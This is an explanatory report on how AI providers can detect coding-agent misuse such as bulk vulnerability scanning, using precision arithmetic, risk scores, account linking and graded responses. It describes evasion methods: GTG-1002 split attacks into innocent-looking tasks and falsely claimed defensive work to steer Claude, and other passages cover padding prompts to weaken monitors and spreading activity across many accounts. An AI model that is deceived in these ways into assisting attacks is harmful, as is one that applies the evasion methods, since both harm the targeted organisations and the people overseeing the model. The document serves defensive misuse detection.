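*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic conditions, hiding simulated cyberattacks in a large stream of harmless coding and web conversations. Its monitor combines weak signs of misuse from many conversations, whereas the standard monitor judges each one separately. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the combined monitor caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations.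 The standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate.

Brown and colleagues give the example of a stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, where stopping 1.47% of the harmless ones means stopping about 400. Even if the monitor had also stopped all 272 harmful ones, about 40% of the conversations it stopped would have been harmful. Misusers in the invented example are 200 times rarer than in that stream. The combined monitor's advantage also narrowed as Brown and colleagues added harmless traffic, so looking across many requests is useful but does not remove the base-rate problem.

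Over five months of real use at CrowdStrike, investigators reviewed 1,925 alerts from ordinary rules and found 71 real cases of abuse, a precision of 3.7%. Drew and colleagues ran the new system alongside those rules, and 23 of its 173 reviewed alerts were real cases, a precision of 13.3%. Investigators therefore reviewed about 27 rule alerts for every real case, but fewer than eight alerts from the new system. The invented precision of 3.8% is realistic for a simple rule, though the abuse CrowdStrike looks for differs from bulk scanning.

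The system first filters out ordinary events. It then scores the rest using information such as the user's browser and network address, details about the customer, and any security investigation already open on that user. Anomaly detection alone had trouble separating malicious from harmless activity. For example, a company's rare but legitimate private network connection could raise the anomaly score.

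The new system would have caught only 39% of 28 known past cases, compared with 4% for the rules. Drew and colleagues had tuned it partly on these cases, so 39% may be too high, although the five-month trial used new data.

### A second test, and the accounts that fail both

Since the breadth test alone is not precise enough, the provider might add a security-question test, which keeps a flag only if at least half of the account's prompts ask for flaws or secrets. Suppose this test keeps 70% of the misusers flagged for breadth. It would keep 2% of all honest accounts, and the provider assumes the same rate among the 2,000 honest accounts flagged for breadth. That leaves 56 misusers and 40 honest accounts, a precision of about 58%. Review now takes 32 hours instead of 690, but the provider misses 44 of the 100 misusers, 20 at the breadth test and 24 more at the security-question test.

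The 2% figure is doubtful because many accounts that open hundreds of codebases belong to people who search for flaws professionally. If 640 of the 2,000 falsely flagged accounts belong to them and the test keeps 90% of those, 576 remain. Adding 2% of the other 1,360 brings the total to about 600, so the test keeps 30% of the false flags rather than 2%. Precision falls to 56/656, or about 8.5%, and review takes about 220 hours.

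The same calculation in odds shows how much weaker the security-question test is as evidence when it keeps more honest accounts. Before any test, the odds that an account is misusing the tool are about 1 to 20,000. A breadth flag is 800 times as likely for a misuser as for an honest account (80% against 0.1%), so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 25. If the security-question test keeps 70% of the misusers and 2% of the honest accounts, it multiplies the odds by 35. If it instead keeps 30% of the honest accounts, it multiplies them by only 2.3.

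A provider could easily miss this if it tried the security-question test on a random sample of accounts. It would see the reassuring 2%, because 640 security workers among 2,000,000 accounts barely affect the total. It has to evaluate the test on accounts that the breadth test has already flagged.

A further test helps only if it wrongly flags different accounts from the earlier tests. Suppose 200 of the remaining 600 honest accounts are doing dependency audits. A check of dependency share could remove nearly all of them without losing many misusers, and precision would rise from 8.5% to about 12%. A check for repeated prompts would remove far fewer of the other 400 if most of them, like account D, also repeat one prompt. In CrowdStrike's trial, the high and critical alerts from the existing rules had missed 19 of the 23 real cases that the new system found, which is some evidence that different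 signals can complement each other.

Waiting is another way to get a second signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the base-rate argument to the share of hackers among a system's users and proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every alarm. A provider could adapt the idea by reviewing only accounts that exceed the threshold in two separate weeks. That would exclude many developers who audit their dependencies once before a release, but security firms would exceed the threshold again the next week. The rule would also miss an attacker who finished scanning in the first week.

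Attackers can also add harmless prompts to weaken a test that measures the share of an account's prompts that ask for flaws. If Account C sent 421 harmless prompts alongside its 420 searches, fewer than half of its prompts would ask for flaws. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that this padding lowered the precision of monitors that judge a user's whole history. Their defence, which keeps each user's most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent, helped but did not solve the problem. For bulk scanning, the provider could count the codebases that an account searches for flaws, because harmless prompts do not reduce that count.

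The honest accounts that remain after all these tests really are unusual. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why researchers studied anomaly detection so much while network operators used it so little. Part of their answer was a "semantic gap", meaning that the system reports unusual activity but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. They also pointed out that normal network traffic varies enormously and that mistakes do far more harm than in areas such as product recommendations. Account D is an example of the semantic gap, because its count is unusual but its work is legitimate.

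The provider also has to decide whether catching more misusers is worth the extra review. In the case with 8.5% precision, dropping the security-question test would flag the 24 misusers it excludes but add about 475 hours of review, or roughly 20 hours per misuser. By the earlier invented estimate, an operator who scans 400 codebases finds about twenty usable zero-days, so spending 20 hours to catch one such operator may be worthwhile. But the 20-hour figure assumes that a reviewer can tell account C from account D in 20 minutes, which isn't possible from usage data alone.

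## Adding evidence about purpose, targets and identity

Account C's records contain 420 codebases, one repeated prompt and almost no edits, and account D's look the same. To turn a flag into a reasoned suspicion, a reviewer needs facts that are more common among misusers than among honest people who scan just as widely. In the invented example, 56 misusers and about 600 honest accounts remained after the two tests, so the odds that a remaining account was a misuser's were about 1 to 11. A fact ten times as common among those misusers would make the odds nearly even, while a fact equally common in both groups would leave them unchanged, however sinister it looked.

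### What marked the riskiest of 832 banned accounts

The largest published study of such facts is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. Guru and colleagues chose them from a larger number of bans because their records were detailed enough to classify.

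The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK groups techniques by tactic, meaning the aim they serve, such as reconnaissance or stealing data. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The researchers then gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

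| Part | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the intent is, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model can help with the requested harm, and how easily the interface allows automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or possible consequences |

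"Vulnerability" here has nothing to do with flaws in software. It refers to what the model and its interface make possible.

Risk formulas in security traditionally multiply such parts, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to notice a person who has built working malware even if there is no known victim yet, or a beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Addition also suits bulk scanning, since account C has no known victim and no stated intent. The drawback is that account D would get the same points for the same work. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed.

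In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The number also varied little with skill. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

Most of the actors (80%) misused Claude Code. Actors who used only one type of interface had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, whether they used chat, the programming interface or agentic coding tools. This is a little surprising, because the vulnerability part gives more points for the programming interface and coding agents.

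The strongest marker was lateral movement, which means using access to one computer in a network to reach others. The 54 actors who used Claude for it averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, since an intruder who is already inside a network probably scores higher on impact. Guru and colleagues did check for circularity in the technical skill component of the score, and removing that component barely changed the ranking. They expect lateral movement to become a weaker marker as more attackers use AI inside the networks they have entered.

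#### Techniques are not codebases

Breadth in this study means the number of different attack techniques, not the number of codebases. Account C makes the same request 420 times, so it might be counted as using only one or two techniques. An intruder working through one company's network could use 30 techniques without opening a codebase. The correlation of 0.27 is therefore no reason to trust or distrust a count of codebases.

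A sample of banned accounts also cannot show how well a signal separates misusers from ordinary users, because it contains no ordinary users. The 80% figure for Claude Code would be useless for detection if 80% of honest accounts used it too. For lateral movement, the study gives a rate of 6.5% among banned accounts but no rate for honest ones. If one honest account in 10,000 asked for help with it, such requests would be 650 times as common among banned accounts and would be very strong evidence of misuse. But many honest accounts flagged for breadth belong to security professionals. If one in twenty of the honest flagged accounts did authorised work of this kind, the ratio would be only 1.3.

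The weak correlation has the same limitation. Everyone in the sample had already misused Claude, and half had used 16 techniques or more, whereas an ordinary developer might use none. A technique count could therefore separate banned accounts from honest ones quite well, even though it correlates only weakly with risk among the banned accounts. The sample also leaves out misusers Anthropic never noticed.

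### GTG-1002 and the importance of orchestration

One actor in the study, GTG-1002, reached the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how this group, which Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored, targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025.

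The group's operators chose the targets. Software they had built around Claude Code then divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked progress across sessions and used the results of one job to set the next. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it. A person needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

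Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The AI also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The campaign used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, across 13 tactics, but dozens of medium-risk actors had similar profiles and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to orchestration: the group linked the stages of an attack and let Claude decide much of what to do next. MITRE now lists the campaign in ATT&CK, but as of June 2026 the catalogue had no identifier for orchestration. This is only one case, and Anthropic had investigated it in unusual depth before scoring it.

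Counting codebases would have been a poor way to find GTG-1002, because the group targeted live systems, and only about 30 of them. Anthropic inferred the degree of automation partly from the speed, which reached several operations per second. It also noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

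Neither speed nor heavy reading would by itself show misuse in a bulk scan. The Apache Software Foundation also ran parallel sessions to scan its own repositories quickly, and any agent that reviews code reads much more than it writes. A better sign of misuse is a chain of actions in which a flaw found in one session is turned into an exploit in another and then used in a command to somebody else's server. Account C shows no such chain, since it repeats a single stage 420 times. To find such a chain, the provider has to connect sessions, because the software that links the stages may run entirely on the attacker's machines.

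### What users say, and whose code it is

Users' statements about what they are doing are the easiest evidence to observe, because they appear in the prompts, but they are also easy to fake. GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Such a claim should therefore reduce suspicion very little. The absence of an explanation shouldn't increase suspicion much, since most programmers have no reason to explain themselves to a coding tool.

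An openly criminal purpose is stronger evidence, though a researcher may ask the model to play an attacker to get a better review. The most useful statements are ones a reviewer can check. If the user of account D names the reward programme they are working under, the reviewer can look up whether its rules cover the 420 codebases.

Ownership of the code is harder to determine. Names in licences and change histories may match the account's company, but a mismatch can be innocent, because contractors often have good reason to work on code that belongs to someone else. Lack of ownership is almost no evidence of misuse when the code is public and open-source. A private codebase belonging to a company with no apparent link to the account is more worrying, because it may be stolen.

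A provider can learn more if the customer connects repositories directly. The terms in Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* allow customers to scan only code that they or their company own and have the rights to scan, which excludes open-source projects outside the company's own codebase. For code on GitHub, an owner must install an Anthropic app and choose which repositories it may read. Each project can hold at most eight repositories, so 420 repositories would need at least 53 projects.

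This shows that the customer controls a repository, but they may not own the code. Someone could copy a stranger's public project into their own GitHub account and give the app access to the copy. For other code hosts, the customer supplies an address and an access token, and a stolen token might work too. These checks also cover only Claude Security, while an ordinary coding agent will open whatever is on the user's machine.

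### How the targets were chosen

Accounts that scan the same number of codebases may have chosen them for different reasons. A list of the most downloaded Python packages suggests a general study. A list of programs used by one country's ministries, or by companies in a single industry, might be preparation for a campaign. GTG-1002's first targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

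But defenders also concentrate on important systems, and a national security agency might scan the programs its ministries use. An attacker who only wants a stock of flaws can work from a list of popular packages. Even if all of an account's targets are companies that invite security testing, that should not clear the account. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, who appeared to collect published bug bounty reports to learn about specific targets before attacking them.

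The provider can usually identify public codebases, but it may not know how the user chose them. If account C's operator makes the list in a spreadsheet and feeds in one project at a time, the reviewer sees only which projects the account scanned. The reviewer can look for something the targets have in common, but 420 projects will nearly always share something, such as a programming language or a popular library. A common feature is better evidence of how the user chose the targets if the user mentioned it or if it also appears in later activity.

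### From finding a flaw to using it

Writing exploits is a more serious warning sign than finding flaws. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation on Fable 5 partly because attackers can use public vulnerability reports or security patches to develop exploits. But researchers often need a small exploit to prove a flaw is real, and maintainers are more likely to believe a report if they can reproduce the problem. A file that crashes a program is ordinary evidence for a report, but an exploit that also hides from security software and installs remote-control software is much harder to explain as a demonstration.

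Moving from a copy of the software to someone else's live system is even stronger evidence. GTG-10007, the espionage group that studied security products in its own lab, also tried to exploit appliances belonging to governments. If the agent contacts the live system itself, the provider can see the command, the address and often the reply, but if the user copies the exploit into another program, the provider sees nothing after the code leaves the session.

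The target's address may not show whether the activity is legitimate either. Many internal networks use the same private ranges, so 10.0.0.5 could be a test machine on a researcher's desk or a server inside a company the user has broken into. Authorised penetration testers also attack live systems and move between machines as part of their job. A reviewer therefore has to find out who owns the system and whether the owner agreed to the test. This evidence also comes late, because a user may have collected flaws for months before attacking a live system.

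### Signs of concealment

ARiES includes attempts to avoid detection in the threat score. In a bulk scan, these might include giving 400 projects the same repository address, removing the authors' names from the files, or switching accounts just before each reaches a limit. Relabelling projects is fairly strong evidence if the provider notices it, because it takes extra work and has few ordinary uses.

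Other signs are much weaker because legitimate users show them too. Companies use private networks that hide where staff are working, researchers keep the names of vulnerable projects secret until there is a fix, and coding agents routinely divide large jobs among helper agents. GTG-1002 also divided its work, which hid its purpose, but the division alone would not have shown that anything was wrong.

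Successful concealment may also make an account look more trustworthy. GTG-50029, the lone hacktivist, worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, and the actor's own tool mixed these requests with those of the legitimate owners. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. A reviewer who checked only the registered customer would find a real business with a normal history. Comparing the new activity with the owner's usual projects, working hours and language would be more informative, although a new employee or contractor can change all of these.

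### Whether the findings reach maintainers

Reports to maintainers are usually sent by email or through a private form, where the AI provider cannot see them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that maintainers hear about the company's own findings privately before the details become public.

A lack of public results proves little, as Anthropic's figures show. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by 2 November 2026, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629, or about 12%. A provider that accepted only published fixes as evidence of honest reporting would conclude that most of this work had produced no results.

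Many real flaws are also waiting to be reported. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates or flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report many genuine ones. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* adds that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond.

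Publication deadlines add to the delay. For flaws reported before January 2027, Anthropic gives maintainers up to 90 days before it publishes details. For later reports, the limit is 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. If account D follows the 90-day rule, it could report every flaw the day it is confirmed and still leave no public trace for three months.

Bounty reports do not prove good intentions either. The ShinyHunters affiliate who collected bounty reports also claimed to have received legitimate bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. The attacker is the only source for the payments in Anthropic's account, but the claim is plausible.

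A provider can sometimes track a finding until it is resolved. Claude Security, for example, rechecks open findings when the code changes and marks them as fixed if the flaw is gone. If account D works outside such a product, it could show the reviewer dated reports or publish hashes of its findings, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's public list keeps the hash and date of a withdrawn finding, so outsiders can see that it was once there.

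### Identity and authorisation

Identity evidence shows who is responsible for an account, and authorisation shows what that person may do. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program collects some of both. Anthropic says an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also provides its legal name, address and business registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

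The programme has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as checking vulnerabilities and analysing malware, and is open to individual researchers. Red Team Access is for organisations that do authorised penetration testing and write exploits. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government.

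Anthropic asks for stricter evidence at higher access levels. A security firm that wants Red Team Access can show, for example, a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An attacker could earn such a credit by reporting a minor flaw, but would still need a business that passes the identity check and meets the security requirements. In-house and government teams must promise that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance, but this doesn't show that any particular scan had permission.

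Anthropic's ordinary approval covers a firm's own code, as well as bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure that the firm does independently. Security work for clients needs a second approval. The first approval should be enough if account D's 420 codebases are public projects that the firm studies on its own initiative. If they belong to clients, scanning them without the second approval would break the programme's terms.

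Verification makes a false name less likely, but a real professional can still misuse the tool. One GTG-10007 operator had been an intern at a Chinese security company. Lack of verification alone doesn't make an account suspicious either. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for flaws, so an honest researcher may never run into a block that would prompt them to apply for verification.

### Putting the evidence together for accounts A to D

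The table adds invented evidence to the four accounts. Account D belongs to a verified firm, and the users of accounts C and D both describe their work as security research.

| Evidence | Can the provider see it? | A: dependency audit | B: one project | C: bulk scan, no reports | D: security firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Yes, if the user gives one | Check before a release | New feature | Security research | Security research |
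| Ownership of the code | Partly | Own project and public dependencies | Own project and public dependencies | Other people's public projects | Other people's public projects |
| Choice of targets | Partly | Lock file | Current project | Popular packages | Popular packages |
| Exploits and live systems | If the agent does the work | None | None | Crash tests on local copies | Crash tests on local copies |
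| Concealment | Partly | None seen | None seen | None seen | None seen |
| Identity | If the provider has checked it | Known company | Known developer | Unverified | Verified firm |
| Authorisation | From documents or the customer | Own project; public code | Own project; public code | None shown | Approved for independent research |
| What happens to findings | Rarely | Updates its own project | Fixes its own project | No reports | Reports to maintainers, after a delay |

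Purpose, ownership and targets support the innocent explanation for A and B. C and D differ only in identity, authorisation and what happens to their findings. For C, these rows mostly record missing information, because the provider cannot see that C's operator reports nothing. An independent researcher who never applied for verification and has not yet sent any reports would look the same to the provider.

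Verification would still help narrow the search. Suppose that 60% of the 600 remaining honest accounts are verified, but only 5% of the 56 misusers are. If the provider sets the verified accounts aside, about 53 misusers and 240 honest accounts remain, so precision rises from 8.5% to about 18%. Most of the remaining accounts are still honest, and about three misusers escape further review.

Suppose that 40% of those 53 misusers have the agent attack a live system without any sign of permission, and that 1% of the 240 honest accounts appear to do the same because the provider cannot see their permission. This group would contain about 21 misusers and two honest accounts, for a precision of about 90%. A reviewer would have good reason to suspect each of these accounts. But the group would leave out 79 of the original 100 misusers, including anyone who, like account C, only reads code and keeps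 the results.

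## Recognising one operator behind many accounts

Suppose account C's operator divides the 420 codebases equally among 60 accounts. The operator still searches all 420, but each account opens only 7 in a week, about half as many as account B, the developer who works on one project. No account comes near the invented limit of 100, so the provider never applies its second test or looks for further evidence.

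*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that its own defence, which judges a user's whole history, works only if the provider can tie different sessions to a stable identifier such as an account. To detect a scan split across accounts, the provider has to count activity across a customer's organisation or a group of accounts that one operator seems to control.

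### Counting for a group

To measure a group's breadth, the provider has to merge the members' lists and remove duplicates, as it did with account B's weekly lists. Adding up the members' counts would be misleading, because sixty colleagues who all work on the same 7 codebases also have counts that total 420, but their breadth as a group is 7. The provider can recognise duplicates only if it uses the same hashing key for all the accounts.

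Dividing the group's breadth by its 60 members gives 7 again and hides the scan. A fixed limit of 100 could flag legitimate work, since a company with 60 developers may pass it in an ordinary week. Comparing a group with others of similar size makes more sense.

Accounts in the same organisation are the easiest to link, because they usually share a billing arrangement. But one operator can register several organisations. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes GTG-15001, a Chinese studio whose dating apps used AI personas posing as real people. Anthropic banned the studio's "fleet of throwaway organizations" along with its employees' accounts.

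### Accounts as a graph

A provider can represent possible links between accounts as a graph. Each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that share some feature. Accounts connected by a chain of edges form a connected group.

| Shared feature | Why one operator's accounts might share it | Who else might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | One card pays for several accounts | A family or small firm |
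| Network | The operator uses one internet connection | Everyone in an office or university |
| Timing | One program hands out the work | A company that runs one job through several accounts |
| Prompt structure | The accounts use one standard instruction | Strangers who copied the same public example |

One weak link can add many innocent people's accounts to a group. Suppose a provider correctly links an operator's 60 accounts by payment card, and the operator spends one day in a shared office where 30 freelancers use the same coding tool. If the provider also links accounts that share a network, the group grows to 90. One of the freelancers also works at a client's office with 200 developers, so the group grows to 290. Of those accounts, 230 (79%) belong to innocent people, most of whom have never been in the same building as the operator.

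Coincidences are also a bigger problem for pairs of accounts than for single accounts, because two million accounts form about 2 trillion pairs. If a timing coincidence joins one unrelated pair in a million, it creates 2 million false edges, an average of two per account. In a graph with random edges, an average above one produces a giant connected group, and an average of two puts about 80% of all accounts in that group. Real coincidences are less evenly spread, but the calculation shows how rare false edges must be.

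The provider can give less weight to features that many accounts share, and link accounts only when two different kinds of evidence connect them. This would exclude the 30 freelancers, who share only a network with the operator. Colleagues at one company would still be linked, since they may share a network, a payment method and a set of standard prompts. That link would be correct, but it isn't evidence of misuse.

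Researchers have long used such links to find fake reviewers and coordinated accounts on social media. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) measures a disturbance in overall activity first and then examines which accounts took part, the reverse of the usual order. This suits manipulation that visibly shifts a total, such as a product's rating, but a scan of 420 codebases would probably be too small to see in the combined traffic of 2,000,000 accounts.

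### The campaigns to copy Claude

The best-documented case of linking AI accounts concerns distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges: more than 13 million by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek.

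In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. It linked the three campaigns to the companies through internet addresses, request metadata (information that accompanies a prompt) and signs of shared infrastructure. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic also gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

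In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The two periods overlap, so the totals shouldn't be added. Some of the increase may be new traffic, and some may come from linking more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

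One operator's accounts can each look ordinary. In another case from the September report, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. By comparison, the single software project documented in *Codified Context* received about 40 prompts a day.

The Alibaba campaign also shows why Anthropic now tries to attribute such activity to a specific organisation instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

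One provider may see only part of a campaign. In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) advise companies to watch for usage out of proportion to a subscription and for new accounts that immediately use the maximum. They also advise correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that pass requests on to several models), which could reveal all 420 codebases in a scan spread over three clouds. But companies would have to share information about their customers with each other, which many customers would like even less than monitoring by one company.

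### How far prompts and timing go

Anthropic has not published how its linking tools work or how often they join the wrong accounts. Two independent studies give some idea of what is possible. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, planted 50 coordinated accounts among real chat users and tried to find them from their prompts alone. Monitors that examined each account separately caught almost nothing. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual topics caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of the test weeks, at a false-alarm rate of about 2%. In earlier tests, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

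Honest users coordinate too, for example when students share a homework deadline or a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. When Khilar simulated harmless groups running a standard maths test on the model, these groups set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks. The planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each main test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use, and sixty accounts among 2,000,000 are only 0.003%.

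*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used only the times at which requests arrived and answers finished. Suppose eight workers controlled by one program share 40 accounts. The accounts take turns being busy, so the number in use varies much less than it would with 40 independent users. The study started with 20% of a group's accounts and used such patterns to rank all other accounts. For several common ways of dividing work among accounts, the method separated the rest of the group from unrelated accounts very well within 20 minutes (AUC 0.92 to 1.00).

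In an hour of real logs from a public AI platform, the method found 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. They probably share one program, but Khilar could not tell who ran them or whether they were doing anything wrong. A legitimate company that spreads one queue of work over several accounts produces the same pattern. In one test, the method identified all of an innocent company's accounts but only 72% of the accounts in a similar simulated campaign.

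If honest shared set-ups outnumber campaigns ten to one, about nine in ten alarms based on timing alone will point to honest users. One version of the method linked accounts whenever one became active just after another finished. On real traffic, very busy accounts then acted as hubs and merged unrelated groups, much as the shared office did in the invented example.

Both studies suggest using these methods to extend a group that other evidence has already identified. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar could recover 96% to 100% of them from their prompts, though that test assumed the campaign's size was known and used thresholds fitted to the test data. Khilar warns that the timing method finds more accounts from an innocent company as readily as from a campaign, so if the first few accounts are wrongly identified, the method will wrongly add others.

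### What carries over to code scanning

Shared payment methods, networks and request metadata could link accounts that scan code, just as they linked accounts that copied Claude. Unlike statistical patterns, these clues don't depend on high volume, which matters because a bulk scan generates far less traffic than a copying campaign. Account C made 16,800 tool calls in a week to scan 420 codebases. Alibaba's copying campaign averaged about 11.5 million exchanges a week, nearly 700 times as many if each tool call counts as one exchange.

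If the scan is divided among 60 accounts, each makes 280 calls in the week, or fewer than two an hour on average. Khilar's test on real logs included only accounts with at least ten requests in the hour. An agent might reach that minimum by making its 40 calls on one codebase in a short burst, but each account would have only seven such bursts in the week.

The choice of codebases can help reveal a single operator, a clue that is not available in distillation cases. Suppose the provider suspects that 60 accounts are all working from a public list of 420 popular packages. If 60 unrelated people each picked 7 packages at random from that list, they would cover only about 267 of them, because many would pick the same package. One operator who divided the list among the accounts would cover all 420 exactly once. The lack of overlap is evidence only if the provider can identify the list, since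 people who choose from millions of repositories seldom overlap anyway. Sixty analysts at account D's security firm would also produce this pattern, because they would divide the work to avoid repeating it.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that searches for cyberattacks spread over several accounts, which is closer to code scanning than the distillation work is. It converts each session into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar sessions from other users. When several fairly suspicious sessions collect in one group, a language model examines them together. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each session separately caught 75% at a similar error rate.

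Account C's identical prompts should be easy to group into one cluster, but requests from hundreds of maintainers checking their own projects would be too. The monitor also triggers a joint review only when individual sessions already look somewhat suspicious, and a plain request to check source code for flaws may never look suspicious enough. The monitor would need to factor in how many unrelated codebases the cluster covers and whether anything else links the accounts.

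Linking accounts also proves less about code scanning than about copying Claude. Anthropic forbids unauthorised copying of Claude whoever does it, and it could check its suspicions about known companies against product releases and staff profiles. Linking 60 accounts that scan code restores the count of 420, but the provider still has to work out whether the operator resembles account C or account D.

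### Stolen keys and resellers

So far, we have assumed that each account is used only by its owner. That assumption fails when someone uses a stolen key. In the GTG-50029 and GTG-50014 cases, the attackers' activity appeared under the key owners' accounts.

Suppose a company normally opens 30 codebases a week, and a thief uses its stolen key to scan 90 others. The account's total of 120 exceeds the hypothetical limit, but the company did nothing wrong. If the thief also uses keys from nine other companies, identical prompts and coordinated timing will link all ten customers in the graph. The link is real because one person is behind the scanning, but every account in the group belongs to a victim. A provider should therefore try to separate the activity within each account by key, network and type of work before it counts codebases or links accounts.

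Resellers cause a different error. They sell access to AI models through accounts they control, so one account can carry requests from many unrelated people. Anthropic investigated an account that had produced a grant application for poxvirus research and found that the account was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen customers, only one of whom was behind the application.

Some resellers are much larger. In July 2026, Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined a service called Poison Claude. The service pools accounts, many of them with free introductory credit, and sends each customer's request through one of them. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. If each active user opened three codebases in a week that no other user opened, the pool would show a breadth of 2,616 codebases even though nobody had run a bulk scan.

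Linking the pool's accounts correctly would identify the reseller but not its customers. Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and in February Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Identity checks on the account holder would not reveal those customers either. Network evidence is also limited because, as Okta warns, malicious traffic can come through ordinary household connections, which makes it risky to block.

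A single customer could also run a real 420-codebase scan through such a pool. The provider might recognise the repeated prompt and group those searches, but the reseller may be the only one who knows which customer sent them.

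## Deciding what to do with a flagged account

After flagging an account and linking it to any others the same person runs, a provider will usually still not know whether that person means harm. The table lists possible responses from mildest to strongest, including several between doing nothing and banning the account. Its evidence column is a recommendation, because no provider appears to have published a scale of responses to bulk scanning.

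| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost if the user is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | A flag | Closer monitoring of private work |
| Ask | A flag that a dependency audit or similar work doesn't explain | A few minutes and some annoyance |
| Slow down | Many unrelated projects and no known reason | Late results |
| Switch to a weaker model | The same, or a risky request | Missed flaws and worse code |
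| Require verification | Wide security scanning that continues | Handing over identity documents, or exclusion for people who can't |
| Suspend | Signs of harm in progress, such as an attack on a live system | Days of lost work |
| Ban | Misuse that a person has confirmed | Loss of the account, its history and any money spent on it |
| Notify others | Confirmed misuse, and a recipient who can act on it | A damaged reputation that the provider can't repair |

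### How sure a provider needs to be

Let p be the chance that a flagged account belongs to a misuser, which for a group of flagged accounts is the group's precision. H is the harm a response prevents when it hits a misuser, and W is the harm it does when it hits an honest user. On average, the response does more good than harm if

p > W / (W + H)

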